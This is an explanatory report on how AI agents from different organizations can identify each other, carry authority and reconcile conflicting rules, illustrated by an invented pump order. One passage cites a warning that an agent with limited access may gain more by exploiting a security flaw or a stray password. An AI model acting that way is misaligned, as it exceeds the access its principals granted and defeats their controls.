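# Reconciling conflicting rules when AI agents from different organizations deal with each other

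## How the rules of two organizations come to conflict

Organizations have begun to use AI agents for routine dealings with outsiders, such as ordering parts or booking freight. When the outsider uses an agent too, each agent works under rules that only its own side wrote, and the two sets of rules may contradict each other. Reconciling them means working out which actions both sets allow and deciding what to do when there are none. The problem is older than AI. Companies have long traded across borders under different laws, and universities with different access rules have long let one another's staff use their computer systems. Agents make the problem more serious because they can close a deal before any person notices the contradiction.

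### Agents, principals and policies

An *agent* is software built on a language model that plans and takes actions for someone, here an organization. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes an agent as working in a loop, in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and plans again. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions and returns the results, and can also hold an action until a person approves it. Because of the loop, an agent can change its approach halfway through a task, so nobody can list beforehand everything it might do. Reid and colleagues point out that this undermines the usual kind of risk assessment, in which someone signs off on a complete list of activities. An organization that wants to limit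 a broadly capable agent has to write rules that also cover actions it did not foresee.

An agent's *principal* is the person or organization that it acts for and that is responsible for what it does. The *counterparty* is the other organization in a dealing, or that organization's agent. A *policy* is a set of an organization's rules that permit, forbid or require actions, and a rule that requires an action is an *obligation*. An organization may give the agent some of these rules as plain-language instructions, which the language model interprets as it works. It may put others in a *policy engine*, ordinary software outside the model that checks a proposed action against written rules.

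A counterparty normally can't see an organization's internal rules. Reid and colleagues give a made-up case in which a company authorizes its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During the negotiation, which lasts days, someone at the company realizes that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's own access system. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, and it closes the deal above the new limit. The buyer's rule was clear and up to date, but it was recorded only in the buyer's system, and in practice the buyer's only recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

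### What the shared protocols settle

Agents now commonly use two open protocols to connect to other systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created, connects an agent to tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google created, connects an agent to other agents. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, illustrate the division with a restaurant that urgently needs an ingredient. The manager's agent reads the restaurant's own inventory through MCP. It then uses A2A to ask suppliers' agents for prices and delivery times, and a supplier's agent may take several turns to respond and suggest a substitute. Two other specialized protocols then structure the checkout and carry proof that someone authorized the purchase.

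MCP and A2A both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation soon afterwards. IBM merged a protocol of its own into A2A that August, and the first stable version of A2A came out in March 2026. A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation on August 17, 2026, and has the support of more than 150 organizations, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The foundation started in December 2025 with fewer than 40 members and has grown to more than 250, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

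A2A is built from four kinds of object, which *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes for developers. An Agent Card is a file, usually at a fixed web address, that lists what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. Its publisher can sign it so that readers can check where it came from. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a current state, such as "working", "completed" or "rejected". Messages carry text or data between the two agents, and an artifact is whatever the task produces. By design, the agent at the other end is opaque to the client, which cannot see its tools, memory, model or plan. The client also cannot see the other organization's policy, apart from the security requirements on the card.

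A shared message format does not settle whose rules apply, and A2A's designers left that question open on purpose. The specification requires an authorization check on every operation, but the boundaries that the check enforces are "defined by each agent's authorization model, not prescribed by the protocol". *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents, points out that the protocol also leaves human approval undefined. An agent can pause mid-task to ask for authorization, and the request can pass up a chain of agents to a person, but the protocol does not define what that person's approval covers, how long it lasts or how anyone revokes it.

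AGNTCY also identifies a more basic difficulty, which is that an A2A request has no field that names the operation. The caller writes something like "restart the payments service in production" in free text, and the receiving agent infers what the caller wants. A policy engine that looks up operations by name has no name to look up at that point. Developers can add such a field through an extension, an optional add-on to the protocol. Jones and Blount defend this arrangement because a generic task model cannot define every rule for commerce or finance, and trying to do so would make the core protocol harder to implement and slower to change. The design is reasonable, but it means that two agents can exchange valid messages about an order when their principals have not agreed on whose privacy rule governs it.

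MCP leaves a similar gap. It relies on OAuth, the web's usual method for letting one program use a person's account on another. According to O'Reilly's *Who authorized that*, OAuth suits a person who clicks "Allow" for a single program, but it does not address a chain of agents in which each passes part of its job to the next. Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, also concludes that the two protocols together supply a common message format but do not establish who authorized a request.

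### How much the two sides have in common

How hard a conflict is to resolve depends a good deal on what the two organizations already share. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

*One organization governs every agent.* If a company's travel agent and its finance agent work under contradictory rules, the company can rewrite either set because it has authority over the whole system. But two divisions of one company can have divergent interests and separate authority, and Reid and colleagues count such divisions as separate organizations.

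*Several organizations share a framework.* Each governs its own agents, but all have accepted common terms. The participants may have written the terms together, as in a standing supply agreement, or a marketplace may have set them for everyone who trades there. The framework has a contractual part, which covers matters such as liability and disputes, and a technical part, such as common message formats and a shared identity system. Participants cannot change each other's policies, but they can hold each other to the terms.

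*No common authority exists.* When agents meet on the open internet, nobody vouches for either one. An organization may not know which principal the other agent serves, or whether the other party is an agent at all. Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty in this setting as possibly hostile, even if it seems cooperative at first. Organizations can still adopt voluntary standards, but the registries and reputation systems those standards need are mostly immature.

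Most of the business dealings that Reid and colleagues found in use belong to the middle setting. In those closest to real bargaining, the other side is still human. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers on behalf of Walmart, within limits that Walmart sets, and people negotiate for the suppliers. HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates by phone and email for operators including DHL and Ryder, and the carriers are largely represented by people for now.

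Software from different organizations already interacts in limited ways. Large retailers run pricing agents that respond to competitors' live prices many times a day on a marketplace that Amazon governs, but these agents do not need to exchange messages. Tencent is connecting its messaging app WeChat to Huawei's built-in phone assistant over A2A, so that users can start a message or a call through the assistant. The Agentic AI Foundation says this link uses "dual authorization". Mastercard's Agent Pay operates in a more open setting. Since January 2026, it has let some Australian cardholders authorize an agent to complete purchases. The merchant and both banks can recognize that an agent made the purchase, but the merchant does not need its own agent.

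In August 2026, language-model agents were not yet settling supply contracts between separate companies, but Reid and colleagues call this a near-term extension of systems that already work. A company can also end up in this situation without choosing to. If it builds an agent to negotiate with human suppliers and one supplier starts using an agent without saying so, the company's agent will be negotiating with an agent the company does not control.

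### An order for 400 pumps

An invented example shows how ordinary rules conflict. Alder, a German manufacturer, wants to buy 400 pumps from Birch, a parts maker in Ohio, at €45 each, or €18,000 in all. Each company has an agent that follows that company's policy.

| Matter | Alder's policy (buyer) | Birch's policy (seller) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The agent may commit up to €20,000 without human approval | None that affects this order |
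| Contact details | Staff names and phone numbers must stay in the EU | Every order needs a named contact; Birch processes orders in Ohio |
| Retention | Staff names and phone numbers must be deleted after 90 days | Birch keeps order records for seven years |
| Payment | 60 days, but Alder would accept 45 | 30 days, but Birch would accept 50 |

Each policy is ordinary and makes sense by itself. The price falls within the agent's limit, so Alder's agent could place the order without anyone at Alder looking at it. A human buyer would probably hesitate when Birch asked for a colleague's name and number on its order form, and might phone someone. At that point, the agents will have only their instructions and whatever checks their principals have built.

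### Four kinds of conflict

The conflict over payment terms is a clash of *preferences*. Alder wants to pay late and Birch wants its money early, but Alder will accept a period as short as 45 days and Birch will accept one as long as 50, so any period from 45 to 50 days is acceptable to both. This range is hard to find because neither side can see the other's limit and each has a reason to conceal its own. If Alder's minimum had been 55 days, the companies could not have agreed on a period unless one of them changed its limit.

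A *permission* can also conflict with a *prohibition*. Birch's policy allows its staff to handle customers' contact details in Ohio, while Alder's forbids those details from leaving the EU. Taken alone, this conflict is easy to resolve, because Birch does not have to use its permission. An order without names or phone numbers would comply with both policies, though it may be less convenient for Birch.

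Birch's demand for a named contact rules out that solution because it sets an *obligation* against a *prohibition*. Birch's agent must obtain a name for an order that Birch processes in Ohio, and Alder's agent must not send one there. This is a *policy conflict* in the strict sense, a case in which no action satisfies both sides' rules. The only exception here is to abandon the order, which would leave Alder without pumps. Alder also cannot send the name now and resolve the conflict later because, as Reid and colleagues stress, a sender cannot take data back once another organization has it, or control what the recipient's agent does with it.

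The retention rules produce another conflict of this type, but after a delay. Suppose Birch's order record contains the contact's name. For the first 90 days, keeping the name complies with both companies' policies. On day 91, Alder's policy requires the name to be deleted, while Birch's requires Birch to keep it for more than six more years. By day 91, the pumps are in use and both agents have long since marked the task as completed.

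Whether that happens depends on which of two things Birch means by "order record". The two retention rules conflict if the record includes the buyer's contact person, but not if Birch's accountants need only quantities, prices and dates. Reid and colleagues give "deadline" and "authorised" as words whose meanings can differ in this way even when both organizations use the same form with the same fields. Such a difference may hide a real conflict or make one appear where none exists. It also tends to go unnoticed, since each agent acts correctly on its own reading and has no reason to stop.

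### Rules that a company can waive and rules that it cannot

The room to resolve any of these conflicts depends on where a rule comes from. A company can waive a rule it made for itself. Alder's managers chose the 60-day payment term and the €20,000 limit, so they can change both immediately. They cannot waive what lawyers call a *mandatory rule*, a rule of law that the parties cannot set aside by agreement. Alder would have to follow such a rule whatever discount Birch offered.

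Many company policies combine legal requirements with the company's own choices. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts transfers of personal data to other countries but allows them under certain conditions. Alder's rule that names and phone numbers stay in the EU is stricter because it has no exceptions. Alder's management could therefore relax the rule, but only as far as the regulation allows. Its agent has less freedom than its management. The agent may accept payment in 45 days because Alder decided beforehand that this was acceptable, but nobody has authorized it to send a colleague's name to Ohio.

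Outsiders can't easily tell where an organization's rule comes from. Birch's seven years could come from a habit of its accounting department or from its reading of a tax statute. Alder can usefully ask for a shorter period if it is a habit, but Birch can't agree to one if a statute requires seven years.

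## Identifying the other agent and deciding how far to trust it

Before Alder can ask Birch to shorten its seven-year retention period, it has to be sure it is dealing with Birch, because anyone can set up an agent called "Birch Sales". Birch has the same problem when an €18,000 order arrives under Alder's name, and it may have more to lose, since it could ship 400 pumps to a fraudster.

Birch should first identify the organization that runs the agent. This may not be Alder, because a company can rent an agent from a software vendor, whose computers then send the messages. Next, Birch has to establish who the agent acts for, because the same vendor may run agents for hundreds of customers. Birch then needs to know what Alder authorized, since an agent that can ask for prices isn't necessarily allowed to buy. Finally, Birch has to check that the authority is still valid, because a principal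 can change it during a negotiation, as in Reid and colleagues' server purchase.

Organizations worked out how to do the earlier checks on people long before they had agents, and most agent standards reuse those methods.

### Federated login

*Federated login* lets a person use one organization's service with an account at another. The person's own organization runs an *identity provider*, software that checks who the person is. The other organization runs the *relying service*, which accepts the identity provider's result and keeps no password for that person. The identity provider issues its result as a *signed assertion*, a short file digitally signed with a private key that only the provider holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file came from that provider and that nobody has altered it.

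Suppose that a human buyer at Alder wants to use Birch's ordering site:

1. The buyer opens the site and picks Alder from a list of employers.
2. The site sends the buyer's browser to Alder's identity provider, with a request that names Birch's site and contains a random one-time value.
3. The identity provider checks the buyer's password and usually something else, such as a code from a phone.
4. It writes and signs an assertion that contains its own name, an identifier for the buyer, the name of Birch's site, an expiry time and the one-time value.
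5. Birch's site receives the assertion and checks the signature with Alder's public key. It also checks the site name, the expiry time and the one-time value.
6. Birch's site looks up what Alder's buyers may do there and lets the buyer in.

The extra checks in step 5 stop particular attacks. Without the site name, for instance, a dishonest service could reuse an assertion it had received from the buyer to log in to Birch's site as that buyer. Most business software follows these steps using one of two standards, SAML or the newer OpenID Connect, which builds on OAuth.

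The login identifies the buyer, but Birch still decides in step 6 what the buyer may do. The procedure depends on Birch having Alder's real public key. If an attacker can get Birch to accept a false key, the attacker's assertions will pass every check.

### A chain of signed statements

Two companies can exchange public keys directly, but that becomes laborious with many partners. OpenID Federation is a standard for getting the keys through a third party. *OpenID Federation 1.1* (Hedberg, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published in final form in May 2026, adds no functions to version 1.0, but it describes the parts that work with any protocol separately from those for login, so developers can also use it for agents.

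The third party is a *trust anchor*, a body whose signed statements all members of the federation accept as a starting point. Every member publishes a signed statement about itself, with its public keys and the name of the body directly above it. Anyone can write such a statement, so it proves nothing alone. The body above also publishes a signed statement about the member that includes the member's keys.

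Suppose Birch belongs to an Ohio manufacturers' association, which belongs to an international trade federation. Alder accepts the federation as its trust anchor and already has the federation's public key. Alder's software downloads Birch's statement about itself, which names the association. It then fetches the association's statement about Birch and uses the keys in it to check Birch's signature. Next, it fetches the federation's statement about the association and uses the keys in that statement to check the association's signature. Finally, it checks the federation's signature with the key it already had. If every signature is good, Birch is a member of the federation, and Alder has Birch's real keys without having dealt with Birch before.

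Every statement must have an expiry time, after which software must reject it. If the association expels Birch, it can stop issuing statements about Birch, and the chain breaks once the last one expires. Short lifetimes make an expulsion take effect sooner, but they also cut off honest members sooner if the association's server fails.

Hedberg and colleagues chose to have federation members manage their own signing keys, as research and academic federations have done for over a decade, rather than rely on the certificates that secure ordinary websites. Computer systems differ in which issuers of those certificates they accept, and attackers have compromised some certificates that were supposed to be trustworthy.

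A member can also publish *trust marks*, signed statements that it meets certain requirements, such as a security standard. The trust anchor can list which bodies may issue each kind of mark. If it names a kind of mark but leaves the list of issuers empty, anyone may issue that mark, so Alder should check who signed a mark before giving it any weight. The bodies above a member can also limit its technical settings through policies that software merges along the chain.

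A valid chain shows that Birch is a member and that its published details are authentic. Hedberg and colleagues distinguish this from everyday trust, which depends on things like past performance and which they leave largely outside the specification's scope.

### Pairs, a shared anchor or a bridge

Direct agreements between pairs suit companies with a few regular partners. Each company can examine the other and set its own terms, and a mistake affects only those two. But if 50 companies all want to deal with one another, they need 1,225 agreements. With a shared anchor they need only 50 enrollments, one for each company. However, they then all depend on the anchor to admit members carefully, and a thief who stole its private key could vouch for anyone.

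A *bridge* suits groups that already have their own anchors and don't want to give them up. The best-known example is the US Federal Bridge certification authority. A *certification authority* issues certificates, which are signed files that tie a public key to a name. US federal agencies had built separate certificate systems by the late 1990s, and the government created the bridge to connect them. The bridge and an agency's authority issue certificates to each other. When someone from the Treasury contacts another agency, that agency's software starts from its own anchor, follows one certificate to the bridge, and then follows another to the Treasury's authority. The bridge also connects systems outside the government, including some that defense contractors use.

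### Matching one organization's levels to another's

Some certificates are more reliable than others. One authority may issue a certificate to anyone who answers an email, while another asks people to appear in person with identity documents and to keep their private key on a smart card. The Federal Bridge's policy has sorted certificates into assurance levels, including rudimentary, basic, medium and high. Other authorities define and name their own levels, so the bridge has to match each of those to one of its own.

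An authority that wants to join submits its written policy. The bridge's governing body compares it with its own policy on matters such as how the authority checks identity, how users must protect their keys and how quickly the authority cancels a lost certificate. Auditors check that the authority does what its policy requires. The bridge then writes the agreed matches between the two policies into the certificate it issues to the new member, and other agencies' software applies them automatically.

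A contractor might issue Silver certificates to people who have answered an email and Gold certificates to people who have shown identity documents in person. The bridge matches Gold to its medium level and Silver to its rudimentary level. If an agency's application requires medium, it will accept the contractor's Gold certificates and reject the Silver ones.

Suppose the bridge mistakenly matches Silver to medium. Anyone who gets into an employee's email can obtain a Silver certificate in that employee's name. At every connected agency, that certificate will pass the identity check of any application that accepts medium certificates from outside. The software detects no problem because all the signatures are genuine. The agencies that let the intruder in had no part in the mistake and may not know that the contractor has a Silver level.

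RFC 5280, the internet standard for these certificates, provides some ways to limit the damage. An authority can restrict how far along a chain anyone may translate levels. If an agency sets this limit to one in the certificate it issues to the bridge, the bridge may match the contractor's levels to its own, but the contractor may not add matches for its own partners. With a limit of zero, even the bridge's matches don't count. The bridge can also restrict the names for which a member may issue certificates, so that the contractor can vouch for its own staff but not for a Treasury official. Neither limit corrects the Silver mistake. Someone has to notice it, and the bridge then has to cancel the contractor's certificate and issue a new one.

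In *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026) propose that each *trust domain* (a set of agents and systems under common governance) define its trust anchors and the assurance levels it accepts. Under this scheme, one company's "verified agent" might have passed a thorough check of its operator while another's might only have supplied a working email address, so somebody would still have to compare the two.

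### Giving the agent an identity of its own

The quickest way to get an agent into Birch's ordering site is to give it the human buyer's password. The federated login would work, but the site would wrongly record that the buyer had placed the order. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned in August 2026 that this kind of sharing had become common. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo argue in *Back to the Future*, a post on NIST's cybersecurity blog, that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the identity of the person or system that operates them. Otherwise, nobody can establish afterwards who did what.

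Fisher and Galluzzo also criticize the long-lived keys that developers often give agents for connecting to outside services. Such a key works for anyone who has it, so it doesn't prove who the holder is, and developers tend to leave copies in configuration files and logs. A safer credential expires quickly and works only if the agent proves that it holds a matching private key, which it never sends. A thief who copies only the credential can't use it. King and colleagues would require this proof between trust domains and recommend credentials that last hours or days.

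Alder's software can use the signature on Birch's A2A Agent Card to check that nobody has changed the listed address or capabilities since the key's holder signed the card. The signature does not prove that the key belongs to Birch, since a fraudster can sign a false card with their own key. Alder needs another way to link the key to Birch, such as a federation's chain of statements. The signature also does not prove that the listed capabilities are real. King and colleagues therefore advise callers to treat everything in an agent directory as untrusted until they have verified it.

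The card describes the agent, but Birch also needs to know who it acts for. King and colleagues' framework requires a credential to identify both the agent and its principal whenever the agent acts for someone else. Birch could then accept orders from Alder's purchasing agent but refuse them from Alder's research agent. The agent's identity should also stay the same when its keys change, so that Birch can still recognize it.

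It's less obvious how precisely to identify the agent. People have often confused a piece of software with one running copy of it, as Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, her account of a November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Alder might run ten copies of the same purchasing agent, and one of them might start a subagent to compare delivery dates. Birch needs to know about the subagent if it can place orders, but probably doesn't if it only reads a public timetable.

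Flanagan also argues that a service can often establish an agent's authority without learning which person granted it. If the credential of Alder's agent named the employee who approved the purchase, sending it to Ohio would break Alder's rule that staff names stay in the EU. The identity check would then cause a policy conflict before the companies had discussed the order. A credential that identifies only "Alder, purchasing department" avoids this, although it doesn't give Birch the named contact its policy requires.

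### Carrying authority from one organization to another

Alder's systems issue access tokens, small signed files that let the agent use particular services. Birch has no reason to accept a token that Alder made for internal use, and Alder shouldn't send one, because Birch might be able to use it to access Alder's own services. OAuth's standard method for replacing such a token is called *token exchange*. The agent presents its existing token to an *authorization server*, the software that issues tokens, and receives a new one that works only at the destination. The new token can list the principal and the agent separately.

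King and colleagues build their framework around this exchange. Alder's agent passes its token and a description of the task to a gateway, a checkpoint between the two organizations. The gateway applies policy and obtains a new token with only the rights the task needs. The request then goes to Birch's agent with the new token and a record of the task. Both the gateway and Birch's side check whether the credentials have been withdrawn, and the systems log each step. This works only if the server that issues the new token accepts the issuer of the old one, so the companies still need an agreement, a shared anchor or a bridge.

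The IETF is standardizing a narrower version, called the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, for companies that already use federated login. Suppose Birch's site already accepts logins from Alder's identity provider. An Alder employee logs in to the agent through that provider. The agent requests a grant from the provider addressed to Birch's authorization server, and the provider checks Alder's policy before signing one. Birch's server checks the signature, applies its own rules and issues an access token. Alder's administrators can see which outside services its agents connect to and can refuse a connection, which they can't easily do when each employee clicks "Allow" separately. The method does little for two companies that have never dealt with each other, because it requires an existing login arrangement.

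These methods can carry fairly detailed permissions. OAuth tokens traditionally used broad labels, such as "orders", which would let an agent buy one pump or ten thousand. A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a token specify details such as an amount and a recipient. While the agents are still bargaining, a token with Alder's €20,000 limit would let Birch check that the order was within the authority of Alder's agent, but it would also reveal that the agent could pay €50 a pump instead of €45. Alder would do better to agree on the price first and then issue a token for a single order of €18,000.

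Permissions also go out of date. If a token lasts an hour and Birch checks only the token, Birch may act on authority that Alder withdrew 59 minutes ago. Birch can check the current status with Alder's server each time, but this is slower and fails whenever the server is down. An hour's delay hardly matters for a price inquiry, but Birch should check with the server before accepting an €18,000 order.

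Human approval is weaker evidence of authority than it looks. Fisher and Galluzzo compare agents that ask for permission too often with attackers who send login prompts until the victim accepts one out of fatigue. If Alder's buyer has already approved 60 requests that morning, a record of the 61st approval may show little more than that the buyer clicked a button.

### Finished standards and drafts

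Most of the basic parts are finished, while several of the parts specific to dealings across organizations are not.

| Specification | What it contributes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect | Limited access tokens; federated login | Finished |
| OAuth token exchange | Replaces a token with one for another domain | Finished |
| OpenID Federation 1.1 | Chains of signed statements up to a trust anchor | Final since May 2026 |
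| A2A version 1.0 | Agent descriptions that the publisher can sign | Stable since March 2026 |
| SPIFFE | Identities for running programs, usually inside one organization | Published and in use |
| WIMSE | Identities for programs that work across several systems | In development at the IETF |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Access to a partner's service through an existing login arrangement | In development at the IETF |
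| King and colleagues' framework | Overall design for trust between domains | Individual draft of March 2026 |

SPIFFE and WIMSE both deal with *workload identity*, which gives a running program its own identity, much as a company gives one to an employee. With SPIFFE, the company's infrastructure checks where and how a program is running and issues it a credential, so nobody has to store a password in the program. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) extends this to programs that call one another across systems. In August 2026, NIST recommended SPIFFE and OAuth 2.0 for companies' agents and described WIMSE and the identity assertion grant as emerging.

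King and colleagues' draft has the least standing of anything in the table. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and this one was set to expire on September 16, 2026. Even some widely used protocols depend partly on unfinished work. MCP follows OAuth 2.1, which was still a draft in February 2026, according to Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

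That paper began NIST's current work on agent identity. In it, Booth and colleagues propose a project to show how companies can apply existing standards to agents, and they ask for advice on some very basic points, including how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The project will start with agents inside enterprises, and its initial work excludes external agents from untrusted sources. It will therefore help Alder manage its own agent sooner than it helps Birch deal with a stranger's agent.

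NIST followed its August post with a second in October 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Neither post is a standard, and the NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the project as still soliciting comments ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI). In a March 2026 response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which publishes OpenID Federation, described a mismatch between the detailed answers that agents expect from identity systems and what organizations have put in place.

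Some companies already offer "Know Your Agent" checks without waiting for these standards. The name comes from the "know your customer" checks that banks must make. Trulioo, an identity verification company, proposed a "Digital Agent Passport" in 2025. In such schemes, a verification company examines the business behind an agent and issues a credential that the agent shows to merchants. This could help Birch with a first order from an unknown buyer, but Birch would have to find out what the verification company had checked. Two such companies may check different things, as in the Silver and Gold problem.

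In August 2026, US intelligence official Doug Cossa called for digital IDs for AI agents and said that the government had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Those agencies have, however, had a bridge for accepting one another's digital certificates for more than two decades.

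### What a verified identity leaves open

Suppose every check succeeds. Birch knows that Alder runs the agent, that the agent acts for Alder's purchasing department, and that it may spend €18,000 today. The agent may still have misread its instructions. If the buyer asked for "the same pumps as last time" and the agent picked the wrong earlier order, Birch will receive a properly authorized order for the wrong pumps. Tight permissions reduce the possible damage, but Fisher and Galluzzo warn that even an agent with strictly limited access may gain more access by exploiting a security flaw or using a stray password.

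An agent's instructions can also be the problem, even if the agent follows them exactly. Birch's agent may be genuine, competent and fully authorized, but it will still put the contact's name into a record that Birch keeps for seven years. As Flanagan says, knowing which software is making a request reveals "remarkably little" about whether to allow it.

Alder should therefore decide how far to trust the other agent based on what it is about to do. It can reasonably discuss prices with any agent that it has traced to Birch, since a bad quotation would do little harm. It should require current proof of authority before it commits to the order. Before it sends an employee's name, which it could not take back, it needs to know which of Birch's rules apply to that name, and identity credentials don't contain those rules.

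## Writing both sets of rules in a form that can be compared

If Birch sent Alder its rules as a document, Alder's agent could read them in seconds and might well notice the clash over retention, but Alder couldn't rely on that. One company's rule concerns "staff names and phone numbers" and the other's concerns "order records", so a search for common words finds nothing. *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (2026) describes the same difficulty in security audits, where organizations describe standard practices in terms of their own roles and procedures. Its software finds relevant passages by matching their meaning, but a person or program still has to judge whether they meet the requirement.

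Rules written in prose also leave things out. Alder's 90-day rule doesn't specify who has to delete the data or when the 90 days start. Alder's own staff probably know, but Birch's agent has to guess.

### The parts of a formal rule

A formal rule has a separate place for each of these facts, as in the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a World Wide Web Consortium standard. *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (Salas, Pareti and colleagues, 2025) lists its main parts: a party, an action, an asset that the action affects, and a rule that permits, forbids or requires the action. Constraints limit the rule to certain dates, places or other conditions. A permission can carry a duty that the party must fulfill first, such as paying before downloading a file.

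In plain structured form, the two retention rules look like this:

| Part | Alder's rule | Birch's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Obligation | Prohibition |
| Who | Any company that receives the data | Birch |
| Action | Delete | Delete |
| On what | Names and phone numbers of Alder's staff | Order records, including the contact's name |
| When | By day 91 after the order | Before the seventh anniversary of the order |

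The table rewrites Birch's obligation to keep records as a prohibition on deleting them, because software can compare the two rules only if they concern the same action. Let *t* be the number of days from the order until Birch deletes the contact's name. Alder requires *t* ≤ 91, and Birch requires *t* to be at least about 2,557. No value of *t* satisfies both, so this is a policy conflict, and the agents can discover it before anyone sends a name.

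The companies also need to agree on how to treat an action that no rule mentions. Salas and colleagues treat anything a policy does not permit as forbidden. Suppose Alder's system does the same, Birch's allows anything its policy does not forbid, and neither policy mentions freight carriers. Birch's agent could then pass the contact's phone number to a carrier without breaking Birch's rules, but Alder's system would count that as a violation.

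Salas and colleagues compare the policy of a company that supplies data with that of a company that requests it. The request passes if the supplier permits everything the requester wants to do and the requester has accepted every obligation the supplier sets. Birch fails both tests because it wants to store the name longer than Alder permits and has not agreed to delete it. This comparison is stricter than a search for policy conflicts. If Birch had no retention rule, it could comply with Alder's, but it would still fail until it explicitly accepted the obligation to delete.

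### What the policy languages can express

Organizations that already use formal policies have mostly written them to control access to their own systems. The policy languages they use therefore work well for determining whether someone may do something now, but less well for stating what that person must do later.

| Language | Main use | Usual result of a check | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| XACML | Access control in large organizations | Permit or deny | Can attach obligations to a decision |
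| Rego | Cloud infrastructure | Allow or deny, though authors can define other results | No built-in form |
| Cedar | Permissions inside applications | Allow or deny; a prohibition always wins | No built-in form |
| ODRL | Terms for using shared data | Depends on the software | Duties, with remedies and consequences |
| Rei, as used in AgenticRei | Research prototype for agents | Permit or prohibit, with any obligations | Obligations, waivers and deadlines |

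Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) chose it partly because people without technical training can read its rules well enough to check them.

Companies that use different rule languages cannot always translate their rules from one to the other. *Brain API* (2026) tested a simple rule language on the example policies that come with Cedar, a policy language, and it could express less than a quarter of them. Its rules compared a field with a fixed value, such as "country equals Germany", but many of Cedar's examples relate two things to each other, as in "the person asking owns the document". However, the prototype never allowed a request that Cedar refused.

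ODRL is the natural candidate for dealings between organizations because European *dataspaces* already use it. These are networks in which organizations exchange data under agreed policies. According to *Extracting ODRL Policies from Business Process Models* (2026), the International Data Spaces Association requires ODRL for usage policies in its protocol, and the European cloud initiative Gaia-X has adopted ODRL's model. But stating a duty in ODRL doesn't ensure that software will fulfill it. In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) examined a widely used connector, the software through which a company joins a dataspace. The connector determines whether a transfer may take place but does nothing about a duty such as "delete after thirty days".

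ODRL's exact meaning is also unsettled. In August 2025, its official formal semantics was still a draft in ordinary language, and researchers have filled the gaps differently. Salas and colleagues count an obligation as fulfilled once one of the parties it covers has acted, whereas an earlier proposal requires all of them to act. If Alder tells "all recipients" to delete a name and Birch has shared it with a carrier, a deletion by either recipient is enough under the first reading, but the second requires both to delete it. Alder and Birch can therefore hold identical ODRL files and disagree about whether Birch has complied.

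### AgenticRei's claim about existing engines

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticRei, a prototype policy engine for agents. "Deontic" refers to the logic of permission and obligation. The engine builds on Rei, an older policy language, and runs outside the language model, where it checks each tool call or message to another agent. In early measurements, each check took less than 10 milliseconds.

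It adds three main things to permission and prohibition. An obligation can arise from a permission, so an agent allowed to install software must notify the security chief after doing so. A *dispensation* waives an obligation in certain cases. A precedence rule sets which of two named rules wins if both apply. In an example that combines all three, a payments agent may not make a large payment alone, but a treasury officer's signed approval overrides that ban. The agent must then report the payment to the authorities, unless the law exempts that class of recipient.

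Joshi and colleagues overstate their case when they claim that the constraints in their examples "mostly cannot be expressed in current production engines". They concede that the simplest of their five examples, which lets anyone read public documents and nobody delete user records, also works in Rego and Cedar. In another, a signed waiver from the compliance office overrides a ban on exporting regulated data. A Cedar policy could allow the same exports by including an exception to the ban for agents that hold the waiver. A further example bans agents from reading health records and automatically covers new kinds of record. Cedar users can get a similar effect by putting resources in nested groups and writing one rule for the top group. Someone has to keep those groups up to date, but AgenticRei's users also have to maintain their hierarchy of concepts.

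Support for obligations is a better argument for AgenticRei, but it isn't new either. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) credits XACML with both obligations and advice. Joshi and colleagues object that XACML leaves obligations to the software that enforces the decision and doesn't track whether anyone fulfills them. In Rego or Cedar, a developer has to build the whole mechanism for obligations separately.

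Joshi and colleagues did not try to write their harder examples in the other languages. Their evidence shows that such rules are awkward to write and audit in existing engines, which is a good reason to want a richer language, but it doesn't show that the rules are impossible to write in them. AgenticRei could record Birch's obligation to delete the name and raise an alarm on day 92, but it couldn't make Birch delete anything. Its precedence rules also need an author with authority over both rules, and neither Alder nor Birch can rank the other's rules below its own.

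### Translating prose with language models

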